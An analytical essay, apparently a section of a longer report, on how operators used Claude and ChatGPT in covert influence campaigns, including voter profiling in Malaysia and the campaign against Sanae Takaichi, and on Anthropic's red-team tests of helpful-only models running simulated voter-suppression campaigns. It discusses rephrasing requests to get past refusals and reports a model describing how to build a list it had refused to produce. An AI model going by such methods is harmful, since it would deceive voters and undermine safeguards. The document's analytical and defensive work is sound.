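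Almost nobody outside the network seems to have paid attention. Anthropic attributes this partly to having stopped the operation early, but the sites were already publishing in September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers accounts it closed from December onwards. The agency therefore had at least about three months, and thousands of articles, to find an audience. It targeted whole countries and relied on readers to come to the sites.

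### Cases in which Claude helped to choose an audience

Anthropic writes that operators use AI to plan campaigns and choose targets as well as to write content. Its cases only partly support this. The last column of the table gives Anthropic's rating on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content that stays in a single community on one platform, to six. The scale measures how far content spreads, so a high rating would not mean that anyone had changed their mind.

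| Operation | What people decided | What Claude did | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKM, France | Countries and political line | Rewrote stories for each national audience | 2 |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, Turkey | To work on Malaysian elections | Built software to profile and target voters in every constituency | 2 |
| Network linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group | To win support in Iran | Helped to profile individuals and talk to them | 2 |
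| Operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | To attack the Muslim Brotherhood | Helped to profile 18 members of the European Parliament | 3 |
| Lone operator, Bangladesh | Party to support, rural audience | Made up the individual news stories | 3 |
| Lone operator, Kenya | Topics, arguments and hashtags | Wrote posts in batches of 50 | 1 |

In the most relevant case, BBS, an Istanbul technology company, used Claude to build a platform that combined census data, election results and millions of voter records for all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. It targeted divisions over race, religion and royalty. Combining that much data used to take a team of programmers and analysts. A planner could use the platform to find places where a small minority could decide the result.

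Anthropic's account doesn't show that BBS used the system to choose which voters or issues to target. Race, religion and royalty are the subjects any Malaysian would name first. The system covers all 222 constituencies, but Anthropic reports no ranking of them by closeness or by cost. The platform also had about 1,000 fake accounts on X, enough for four or five per constituency if BBS had spread them evenly. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account, which would make him look popular everywhere. BBS's dashboards recorded millions of views for another official, but Anthropic could not verify them and found no sign that the operation had reached real communities.

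Claude refused requests involving a dossier of invented allegations and language that openly described a psychological operation. Anthropic mentions no refusal over the constituency profiles, perhaps because honest campaigns routinely make them.

The Iranian exile network worked on a much smaller scale. It collected material from over 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. It used 51,944 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people. Reading those messages at ten seconds each would take a person 144 hours, so a model saves about a month's work. This method suits an operation trying to win over particular people, but an election planner would have to build such profiles for thousands of voters who may never have written publicly about politics.

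The same report describes a similar surveillance case, in which an Iranian unit had Claude analyse hundreds of thousands of posts and ended up with 39 opposition accounts to watch. The unit's aim was also to find people who had already spoken out.

In Bangladesh the operator left more of the invention to Claude. He chose the party, the audience and the tone, and Claude made up the events. His program requested 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, and he planned to use the results in livestreams for villagers who could barely read. Anthropic found no evidence that the material spread beyond the channels that carried it.

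Claude did not choose the country or the cause in any of the nine cases. The operation with the widest reach, a Russian one in the Central African Republic rated at four, had the least need for clever targeting because it had the use of a radio station that people already listened to. Its operator gave Claude the topics and talking points and had it write the scripts.

### What Anthropic cannot see

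Anthropic can see an operation being built in Claude, but it loses track of the content once the operator posts it elsewhere. It often can't identify the client. It also can't see what people decide before they open Claude, and in the Central African case it concluded that most of the planning had happened offline. Claude may therefore have had less influence on the choice of targets than the chat records suggest, or another company's model may have had more.

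Requests for help with targets are also harder to recognise than requests for fake posts. A journalist, a student and a foreign agent might all ask which Malaysian constituencies will be close, and nothing would distinguish the agent until the next request. Anthropic's cases probably overstate the share of misuse that consists of writing, because a request for 50 tweets in the voices of invented Kenyans is easy to spot.

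The nine cases are also weak evidence of how common misuse was around the US midterms of November 2026. Anthropic picked them because they were notable, published them before the vote, and tied none of them specifically to it. Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 election prompts in pre-release tests, but those tests didn't measure how people use the model.

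Even an accurate rate of misuse could understate the scale of an operation. The Bangladeshi operator's known output, about 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, amounts to roughly 100 batches. If he made one request per batch while other people made 10 million ordinary requests about elections, his share would be 0.001%. Software like the Malaysian platform could account for an even smaller share, because once Claude has built it, the operator can run much of it without Claude. Counting accounts could also understate the scale, since LKM ran all 70 of its sites from a single Claude account.

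A low rate on Claude would also exclude anyone who uses another company's model or runs an open-weight one privately. The operators Anthropic catches may also be the careless ones. The Iranian users it caught, for example, hid their location behind foreign phone numbers but then named their institutions and job titles in conversation with Claude.

### An American request for the same tools

US Special Operations Command wanted technology much like what GoLaxy had offered the Chinese government. In August 2025 The Intercept reported on a list of technology the command hoped to buy within five to seven years. The list included AI agents that would read what people were posting, assess the situation and reply in line with the command's objectives. The agents would also "suppress dissenting arguments" and study people who tried to discredit the command's messages, so that it could write to them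 more persuasively.

The command told The Intercept that its AI tools require human oversight and that its online operations do not target Americans. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, argued that countering operations on China's scale probably requires AI. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, answered that offensive and defensive uses rely on the same technology. There are some grounds for her concern, since Reuters revealed in 2024 that the Pentagon had secretly spread false claims in Asia that a Chinese COVID vaccine was fake.

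One part of the list goes further into target selection than anything Anthropic caught. The command wanted to simulate individuals, groups and "entire societies" so that its planners could test campaigns before running them. Planners could use an accurate simulation to compare audiences, issues and moments as well as messages. Given the current weaknesses of simulated voters, the simulation would be most likely to go wrong in the places American planners know least about, where they would also find mistakes hardest to notice. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, warned that a model asked about a poorly understood country will probably produce the answers planners already want to hear, a problem the Kremlin already had with its contractors.

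## Operators who used ChatGPT to plan or choose issues, 2025 to 2026

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia. The user wanted advice on strategy, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), whereas most operators caught using AI, including the networks run on Claude, wanted posts, translations or software.

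### The plan against Sanae Takaichi

The user already had six themes and wanted ChatGPT to help turn them into a plan.

| Theme | What the user proposed | In the later status report? |
|---|---|---|
| Takaichi herself | Post negative comments and amplify them | Yes |
| Immigration | Send Japanese politicians complaints from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents | Yes |
| Cost of living | Use fake accounts and recruit local internet users to create pressure online | Yes |
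| Far-right links | Accuse her of far-right leanings | Yes |
| US tariffs | Stir up anger at America to distract from relations with China | Yes |
| Inner Mongolia | Spread positive comments about conditions there | No |

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. At the end of October the user returned with a status report, clearly on the same campaign, and asked ChatGPT to polish it. The operators had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT and kept five of the six themes, so the refusal delayed them by two weeks at most. Another model may have originally suggested the themes, since the user reported experimenting with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, but nothing in OpenAI's account shows this.

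Choosing these themes took no special insight, since immigration and the cost of living were already major subjects in Japanese politics, and calling a conservative politician far-right is a standard attack. Posing as foreign residents was a poor choice, because foreigners can't vote in Japan's national elections and politicians have little to fear from their complaints. Japan's parliament elects the prime minister, and Takaichi's party had no majority there in mid-October, so her immediate prospects depended on a few politicians in other parties. The plan included writing to politicians, but OpenAI describes no attempt to pick out those whose votes were in doubt.

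The campaign also seems to have lacked a fluent Japanese speaker. It launched a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", then switched in November to a version that sounded more natural in Japanese. One cartoon about American beef had a Chinese title and a Japanese caption. A current model would have corrected both mistakes in seconds, but that help would count as content uplift.

Hardly anyone saw the results. By late November the most popular YouTube video OpenAI found had four views, and the most popular cartoon on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. The posts on X typically got no response. OpenAI probably found only part of the campaign, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

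This project was part of a much bigger system. The user wrote that 300 people in one province worked on such operations, and that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments. Ben Nimmo, who investigates these cases for OpenAI, called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained" in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

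OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that likes and retweets are the wrong way to measure China's operations. This is fair when the target is a dissident, because harassment only has to reach the person it is aimed at. The user described operators spreading a fake obituary of one dissident and posing as American immigration officials to frighten another, and some of the user's reports claimed that dissidents had become less active or given up. But a campaign to turn the Japanese public against a politician needs an audience, so likes and retweets are still relevant to measuring it.

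### Electricity bills and data centres

Another group of Chinese operators took up an issue that many Americans already cared about. Posing as Americans on X, they complained that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls this the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign. The operators were probably part of a private technology company that worked for provincial governments.

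People, not ChatGPT, chose this issue. In one case they started from a regional newspaper's reporting on a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays generators in advance to be available when demand peaks. They told ChatGPT to link the rising auction prices to data centres and AI, and to argue that households would end up paying. ChatGPT then produced comments and images making that argument.

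The auction resembles the invented bridge toll, since it is a dull regional matter that affects what people pay every month. Whoever chose it had evidently read beyond the national headlines. But the operators made little use of it. They used the hashtags #capacityauction, which few people angry about their bills would search for, and #datacentersuccess, which seems to promote the industry. A capacity auction affects bills only in the area the grid serves, and OpenAI mentions no attempt to reach the people who live there.

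The campaign attracted little genuine engagement, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own activity. OpenAI depends on data centres and would benefit if opposition to them looked foreign, but its evidence doesn't support that impression. Americans were worried about their bills before the fake accounts appeared, and the accounts seem to have added almost nothing to that worry.

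The operators asked ChatGPT to write and edit their work reports. One report proposed a more ambitious plan for Facebook, which was to combine ordinary posts with advertisements and repeatedly test topics, formats and audiences. Such tests could have shown which groups responded to which issues, though they would probably have measured only clicks and comments. OpenAI does not report any test results or say how much of the strategy came from ChatGPT.

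### What OpenAI's impact scale measures

Like Anthropic, OpenAI rates many operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised before he joined OpenAI. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* explains the scale's two lowest levels and its highest, and OpenAI's 2026 reports describe most of the others.

| Level | How far the operation spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
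| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream news media |
| 5 | Prominent public figures |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, such as violence |

OpenAI rated "Tech and Tariffs", another Chinese campaign in its June report, at level one. It did not separately rate Data Center Bandwagon or the campaign against Takaichi.

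The scale is practical because outsiders can usually observe how far a story has spread, but it is a poor guide to target selection. If the operator in Tarn persuaded 150 commuters in one local discussion group, and their votes decided who governs the country, the operation would be at level one, along with campaigns that nobody read.

How far a post spreads also depends heavily on who posts it. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on X. One got more than 150,000 views when an account with over 600,000 followers posted it, while another, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57. The tweets were worded differently, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

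The same Rybar user also asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, asked how elections work in Burundi and Cameroon, and sketched options for a campaign in Madagascar that included inflaming protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI does not describe ChatGPT's answers, and it found no activity in Africa that matched the proposals. Rybar was offering these services to clients, so the choice of countries may have depended more on who might pay than on where an operation could change a result.

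### Dark Clark and the schools in Lima

The first operation that OpenAI placed at level five was a Russian one, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) calls "Dark Clark". It tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and, to a lesser extent, to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

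The operators did use ChatGPT to produce some campaign material, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

The operation reached level five through a hoax in Peru. By their own account, the operators emailed schools in May 2026, posing as Lima's regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian outlet reported one such event. A Polish outlet then covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European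 Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

If the operators planned all this, they found a less obvious leverage point than any in the Social Design Agency's American plans. A school event in Lima has little effect on Peruvian politics, but it can cause anger in Poland, one of Ukraine's neighbours. In that respect it resembles the ferry announcement in the invented country. The operators claimed to have placed the stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, which suggests that they had Poland in mind. However, they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warns against trusting their claims of impact. The politician may already have disliked Bandera's admirers, so the response does not show that the hoax changed anyone's mind.

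The published accounts do not suggest that ChatGPT came up with the hoax. Anyone who follows relations between Ukraine and Poland knows how divisive Bandera is. The unusual part was involving schools in Peru, where teachers might carry out an official instruction without knowing much about Bandera.

The operators' activity in Argentina was more conventional. They claimed credit for anti-government graffiti in Buenos Aires and a fabricated story that President Javier Milei had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Lautman (2026) notes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that researchers had already linked both to Politology, a network that grew out of Yevgeny Prigozhin's organisation. OpenAI could not determine whether Politology was also behind Dark Clark.

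Forbidden Stories found leaked documents in which Politology's own agents claimed to have placed about 250 articles in more than 20 Argentine outlets between June and October 2024. Their budget was around $280,000, or about $1,100 per article. The agents had picked three issues on which they wanted to change public opinion, so here too people chose the issues, and the money was spent on getting articles published.

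Of the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Where an operator places its material may therefore affect its reach more than which model it uses.

### What the local researchers added

The Dark Clark operators also appear to have controlled the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Under the false name Mia Clark, they hired researchers in Latin America, paid their salaries and directed their work. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. They interviewed experts, and OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the centre, many with original research.

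Operators with access to ChatGPT still paid people to do research, more likely to gain credibility and contacts than to choose which voters to target. The Indian diaspora is an odd research subject for anyone trying to find wavering voters in Bolivia. An expert may agree to talk to a real researcher who lives in the region, and genuine articles make a front organisation look respectable. The Texan activist who helped the Internet Research Agency in 2016 was also useful mainly for his contacts.

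Another Russian operation tried to get the same respectability more cheaply. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as a community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of level three. The hired researchers don't explain Dark Clark's higher rating, which came from the school hoax. No published account links them to the hoax.

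Local knowledge could still be valuable to a planner. In the invented country, spending 10,000 crowns on the toll campaign in Tarn gives a 0.3% chance of changing the result, compared with 0.2% in Brannock, the obvious choice. But suppose there is a 30% chance that the council has privately agreed to exempt commuters, which would leave the campaign with no effect. Tarn's figure then drops to 0.21%, barely better than Brannock's.

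A resident who knows what the council has agreed can tell the operator when to move the money to Brannock. This raises the overall chance by 0.06 points, to 0.27%. Buying the same increase in Brannock would cost 3,000 crowns, so the operator could sensibly pay the resident up to that amount. A model with web access could provide the same information for almost nothing if the council had published it, so the resident is worth paying only for information that nobody has written down. No published account shows the Dark Clark operators asking their researchers for this kind of information.

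### Who made the decisions

People made nearly all the known planning decisions in the three main cases.

| Decision | Campaign against Takaichi | Data Center Bandwagon | Dark Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The user: discredit Takaichi | The operators: turn Americans against data centres | The operators: damage Ukraine's reputation |
| Issue | The user: six themes, later five | The operators, in one case from a regional newspaper | The operators: Bandera, in the Peruvian hoax |
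| Audience and place | The user: the Japanese public and politicians | The operators: Americans in general | The operators: schools in Lima, then the Peruvian and Polish press |
| Moment | After her remarks on Inner Mongolia | During news coverage of the capacity auctions | May 2026, for reasons unknown |
| ChatGPT's part in planning | Refused to advise, then received a report to polish | Helped with work reports, including one on Facebook strategy | None reported, apart from reports to superiors |
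| Level on the Breakout Scale | No rating | No separate rating | 5 |

Much of the table relies mainly on the operators' own reports. These reports could understate the model's role, because an employee who got an idea from a chatbot might not admit it to a superior.

### Why refusal is a weak barrier

The request about Takaichi was easy to recognise because it involved fake email accounts and a plan to discredit a named politician. The user could have left those details out and asked only which economic complaints were hurting her most, which any Japanese opposition party would also want to know. Covert campaigns differ from lawful ones mainly in hiding who is behind them, which affects the accounts and the messages much more than the choice of targets. An honest party in the invented country would also ask which of the governing party's voters dislike the toll, where they live and when the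 council will vote.

ChatGPT's other responses follow the same pattern. When the Data Center Bandwagon operators asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, it refused to write personal attacks. But it did write their comments about electricity prices, which an American with a high bill might have posted.

In another case, users who were probably in China asked ChatGPT where US federal offices were and asked for a ranked list of states with many federal agencies and officials. ChatGPT answered from public sources. The users were also drafting emails from a supposed consulting firm to American officials and policy analysts, and OpenAI thought they might be trying to recruit the recipients for a foreign intelligence service. The ranked list was a simple form of target selection, though the request looked harmless by itself.

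A stricter filter would mostly block honest people. If one in 10,000 people who ask about swing voters is running a covert operation, a filter that catches 90% of the operators and wrongly refuses 1% of everyone else would turn away about 111 honest users for each operator it stopped. Small campaigns that can't afford consultants would probably lose the most, while an operator could rephrase the question or split it into several harmless ones.

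An operator can also use other models, including open-weight ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the people the company bans increasingly appear to use several models. Lautman cites an investigation that found Politology had been paying for both ChatGPT and Claude.

Refusing such requests still has some value. The Data Center Bandwagon operators used ChatGPT even though OpenAI does not allow access from China and capable Chinese models were available. OpenAI could not determine why. If they found ChatGPT better or more convenient, losing it hindered their work.

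OpenAI achieved more by monitoring the Takaichi user than by refusing the request. When the user returned to have a status report edited, investigators learned from it that the campaign had started and which hashtag it used, and they traced it across several platforms. If the user had switched permanently to a private model after the refusal, OpenAI might never have linked YouTube content with four views to a Chinese police operation.

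## How AI companies test models for running influence campaigns

Records of misuse cover only what operators have asked for, and released models refuse some of those requests. To find out how much a model could help an operator, a company therefore has to test a version that never refuses. Anthropic has done this since April 2026 by having versions of Claude run simulated influence campaigns. It publishes the scores in its system cards, the safety reports it releases with its models.

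### The simulated campaign

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how the company tests the model's ability to run influence campaigns. The company starts with a "helpful-only" model, which has had less training to refuse harmful requests than the version customers get. It connects this model to software that imitates several social media platforms, with tools for acquiring accounts, posting and tracking how posts perform. It gives the model one of two campaigns to run over several weeks of simulated time. In the voter suppression scenario, the model has to use fake grassroots activity to depress turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In the polarisation scenario, it has to find divisions between demographic groups and deepen them with emotional messages tailored to each group's culture.

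The simulated platforms ban accounts and limit how often the model can act, so it has to adapt to keep the campaign running. Claude also plays the users the campaign tries to influence. Anthropic then scores the campaign against a list of criteria. The ordinary versions of these models, with their full safety training, refuse both tasks.

The polarisation scenario is closer to target selection, because the model has to find the groups itself. In the other scenario, naming the candidate already points to that candidate's supporters, though the model may still choose among them. But finding a division is easy if any will do. The Turkish company that used Claude to profile Malaysian constituencies, for example, targeted the familiar divisions over race, religion and royalty. The word "demographic" also steers a model towards divisions like these and away from issues like the bridge toll in Tarn,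 which divides people of the same party, age and religion by how they get to work.

### Scores from April to June

At first, Anthropic scored each campaign against 70 success criteria. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises the first results, for Claude Mythos Preview and two earlier models. Anthropic added three more models in its June card for Claude Mythos 5. For that card, it ran each scenario three times at each of three levels of platform friction. The percentages are the average share of criteria that a helpful-only model met.

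| Model | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 57.1% | 46.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Mythos 5 | 67.1% | 46.8% |

In April Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview needed substantial human direction for most steps of an influence campaign, and outside evaluators agreed. The model could not manage its personas and accounts well by itself, coordinate its posts, or deceive large numbers of people individually. Anthropic reached much the same conclusion about Mythos 5 in June.

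Mythos 5 scored lower than Opus 4.8, although it was more capable in most other respects. Anthropic attributes the difference to how the models handled their accounts. In the voter suppression scenario, Mythos 5's accounts behaved in ways that made them easier to detect. In the polarisation scenario, it struggled to keep its accounts coordinated once the platforms had flagged them as fake. These problems would have lowered its score by the same amount even if it had picked the best possible audience.

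All six models did worse in the polarisation scenario. Anthropic explains Mythos 5's weaker result there in terms of coordination, and the criteria for that scenario may have been stricter, so the results don't establish that finding the right groups was the hard part.

### The harder test introduced in July

By July Anthropic thought that platforms' defences and operators' methods had become more sophisticated, so it rebuilt the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists the changes. The model now has to find a phone number and an email address before it can create an account. It can read replies to its posts, and the operator may change the campaign's objective halfway through. Difficulty now depends on the number of personas and platforms and the length of the campaign, rather than on platform friction. Anthropic also rewrote the scoring criteria to make them more objective,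 with a maximum of 32 points.

Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reports the median of the eight runs at the highest level.

| Model | Voter suppression, out of 32 | Polarisation, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

A share of 70 criteria can't be converted into points out of 32, so the two tables don't show a single trend. The order of the models also changed. Opus 4.8 was clearly ahead of Mythos 5 in both scenarios on the old test, but on the new one it is three points behind in voter suppression and half a point ahead in polarisation. Three of the five models also now score better in polarisation than in voter suppression. A model's apparent skill therefore depends a good deal on how Anthropic builds the test.

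Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on the new test, scoring 5.5 points higher in one scenario and 5 points higher in the other. Anthropic does not report how much the eight runs varied, so a half-point gap between two models means little. A gain of at least five points in both scenarios is much less likely to be due to chance.

The Mythos 5.1 card appeared on 1 September, less than six weeks after Anthropic had written that Opus 5 would need substantial human direction for many steps of a real campaign. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed the model's helpful-only version above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Mythos 5.1's successor on 9 November. But this version of the test could barely register a further improvement, because Mythos 5.1 was already within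 four points of the maximum in both scenarios.

### What Anthropic's two tiers require

The scores help Anthropic judge a model's capacity for "harmful manipulation", for which it has defined two levels of capability. At Tier 1, a model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. At Tier 2, it can run a deceptive operation from start to finish, "with systematic targeting", under less than 10% human oversight. Under the September card, a Tier 2 model must also be able to build relationships and exploit trust without help, and to change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

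"Systematic targeting" is the only part of either definition that directly concerns whom an operation addresses, and the cards don't define it. Targeting can be systematic but bad, as with the Social Design Agency's plan for four fake accounts in every American state. Spending the whole budget in the district with the closest result in the last election would also be systematic. On a plain reading, a model could meet this part of the definition without choosing better targets than a simple rule would.

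The limit on human oversight also doesn't determine who chooses the targets. Suppose an operation runs 100 personas for four weeks, and each persona requires 20 decisions a day about what to like, share or answer, for a total of 56,000. If people set the goal, audience, issue, place and moment and reconsider all five every week, they make another 20 decisions. People therefore make about 0.04% of the decisions, even though they choose all the targets. Most of the real operations that used Claude divided the work in roughly this way, with people picking the country and the cause.

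Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored within the range the company associates with Tier 2, but classifies the result as inconclusive for two reasons. First, the test appears saturated, meaning the model scores too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish levels of ability near the threshold. Second, Tier 2 depends partly on things only people can experience, such as coming to trust someone or still holding a changed belief later. Claude played the users in the simulation, so a high score does not show that the campaign would work on real people.

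I find the argument from simulated users much stronger than the one from saturation. A model that gets nearly every question right on an exam may be far better than the exam can measure, or the exam may be too easy to matter. Saturation is a reason to doubt that the model has passed the threshold only if the test is easier than the threshold. If it is, Anthropic should not have associated the top of the scale with Tier 2.

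The position of the threshold is also unclear. Anthropic considered Opus 5, which scored 26 points in the polarisation scenario, well below the ability to run an autonomous operation, while Mythos 5.1's score of 28.5 put it in the Tier 2 range. If the range was the same for both models, 2.5 points separate a model that needs substantial human direction from one that might need almost none. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, asks Anthropic to clarify what score would trigger its biological threshold, and the same question applies to its threshold for influence operations.

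Anthropic handles uncertainty about biological and chemical weapons more cautiously than uncertainty about influence campaigns. It writes that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, so it treats its recent models as if they can and protects them accordingly. After the "inconclusive" result on influence campaigns, it has not said that it treats Mythos 5.1 as a Tier 2 model, only that it is improving its safeguards while it develops a more realistic test. The difference is defensible, since a mistake about a pathogen could kill far more people than a mistake about fake accounts.

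The main safeguard is the model's refusal to help, which Anthropic tests separately. Anthropic forbids using Claude to run deceptive political campaigns. Mythos 5.1 responded safely to 99.67% of single requests that broke Anthropic's election rules. It responded appropriately in 90% of longer conversations, in which a simulated user gradually pushes for more. In one of these conversations, it kept refusing to draw up a list of supporters with invented identities but described how someone could construct one.

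One of the twelve situations in these longer tests is psychographic voter targeting, choosing voters by their personality and values, as Cambridge Analytica claimed to do. Experiments suggest this is not very effective. An operator would probably gain more from asking which districts will be close, and no company could sensibly have its model refuse that question.

### Whether execution alone could earn a high score

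Anthropic has not published the 32-point list of criteria. In June it gave two examples from the older list of 70: posting at realistic times for a stated location, and revising content in response to engagement data. Neither gives a model credit for choosing an audience. For the first, the model is already given the location, and for the second, following engagement data can lead a campaign to a safe district like Ashwick.

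The results tables in the later cards label the measure a "campaign execution score", but Anthropic says the test scores how effectively a model can "plan and run" an operation, and the polarisation scenario presumably gives some credit for identifying fault lines. A model also has to rethink its plan when the operator changes the objective, and doing that well can require choosing a new audience. If the goal changes from lowering turnout to spreading division, the opponent's lukewarm supporters may no longer be the best people to reach.

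The published scores put some limits on how badly Mythos 5.1 could have done at choosing an audience. A run that scores 28.5 out of 32 has lost 3.5 points. If the choice of audience is worth three points or fewer, the model could have failed at it completely and still earned that score. If it is worth eight points, the model must have earned at least 4.5 of them. Anyone who knew how many points audience choice is worth could therefore say much more about what the September result means for target selection.

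A model could get full marks for targeting just by explaining its choice well. Suppose a model in the invented country chooses Ashwick because it has the most persuadable voters, and lists the groups it will address there. An evaluator could reasonably find the plan specific, well argued and consistent with the messages. To see that the plan wastes money, the evaluator would need to know how likely a vote in each district is to change the result. Anthropic's descriptions of the simulation mention platforms, accounts and engagement, but not districts, margins or votes.

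The skills the test does measure would still be useful to influence operations. Within days, platforms removed almost 200 accounts belonging to the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, and GoLaxy complained about how much work it took to build up its fake accounts. A model that could keep a network of fake accounts running would have solved a problem that held both back. It would make existing operations bigger and cheaper, but they would still target the audiences their planners had chosen.

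### Whether simulated users can reveal a good target

Simulated users create a further problem in tests of how a model chooses its audience. The planner and the voters are both versions of Claude, so they are likely to reflect the same assumptions about who can be persuaded. If Claude associates young tenants with disillusionment, the planner will target them, and a copy of Claude playing a young tenant will tend to act disillusioned. The campaign then appears to have found a vulnerable group, even though the result only reflects agreement between two copies of the same model.

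This can cause a large error. Suppose a planner chooses one of ten audiences for the toll message, the standard deviation of responses across audiences is half the average response, and the planner's forecast correlates with real responses at only 0.3. The real gain over a random choice would be about 23%. But in a simulation where voters behave just as the planner predicts, the forecast would look perfect and the gain would appear to be about 77%, even if the forecast were uncorrelated with real voters' responses.

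GPT-4's success at forecasting average effects suggests that a simulated public could help to test a planner's choice of issue. A simulation can also show whether the planner switches to another audience when one ignores it, especially if the evaluators give the simulated users reactions that the planner can't predict. It can't show that a real audience would respond the same way.

### Detroit, Atlanta and Las Vegas

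*Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, had named Detroit, Atlanta and Las Vegas as targets for an operation to discourage Americans from voting in the 2026 midterms.

Detroit, Atlanta and Las Vegas make some electoral sense as targets, but anyone could arrive at them by picking the largest city in each of several states that are often closely contested. All three states were among the six swing states that the Social Design Agency listed in 2023. Detroit and Atlanta are overwhelmingly Democratic, so lower turnout there would mostly reduce one party's vote. Las Vegas is a weaker choice because its voters are much more evenly divided, so lower turnout would reduce both parties' votes.

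An obvious target can still be a good one, and the model chose better than the Russian advertisers of 2016, who concentrated on New York, Missouri and Maryland. But it had no advantage over the rule, which is the more important comparison. Naming whole cities is also only a small part of targeting. Detroit has more than 600,000 residents, and a planner would still have to decide which of them might not vote and why. A newer model with access to local news might choose less predictable places, but a planner would need evidence that they were better targets.

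### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European code

AI companies disagree about whether manipulation is among the gravest risks of their models. Anthropic excludes it from the thresholds of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it says cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The two manipulation tiers are in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic published it in December 2025 to meet a Californian law on frontier AI, and also uses it to comply with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The tiers are probably based more on the European code, because the Californian law concerns catastrophes measured in deaths, serious injuries and billions of dollars of damage.

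In 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on which dangerous abilities to track before a release, listed persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. The revised framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and the company decided that persuasion did not fit. It said it would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules and by investigating misuse.

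OpenAI's reasoning is consistent, since few influence operations could plausibly kill thousands of people. But a definition based on deaths and money leaves out most of what people fear from election interference, including the wrong candidate taking office. OpenAI's investigations have been useful, as the campaign against Takaichi showed, but they start after someone has misused a model. They can't measure how much better an operator would choose targets with a model that never refused. OpenAI also loses sight of operators who switch to a private model.

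In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It set a threshold, which it called exploratory, for models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Its reason was that such misuse could cause harm on a severe scale.

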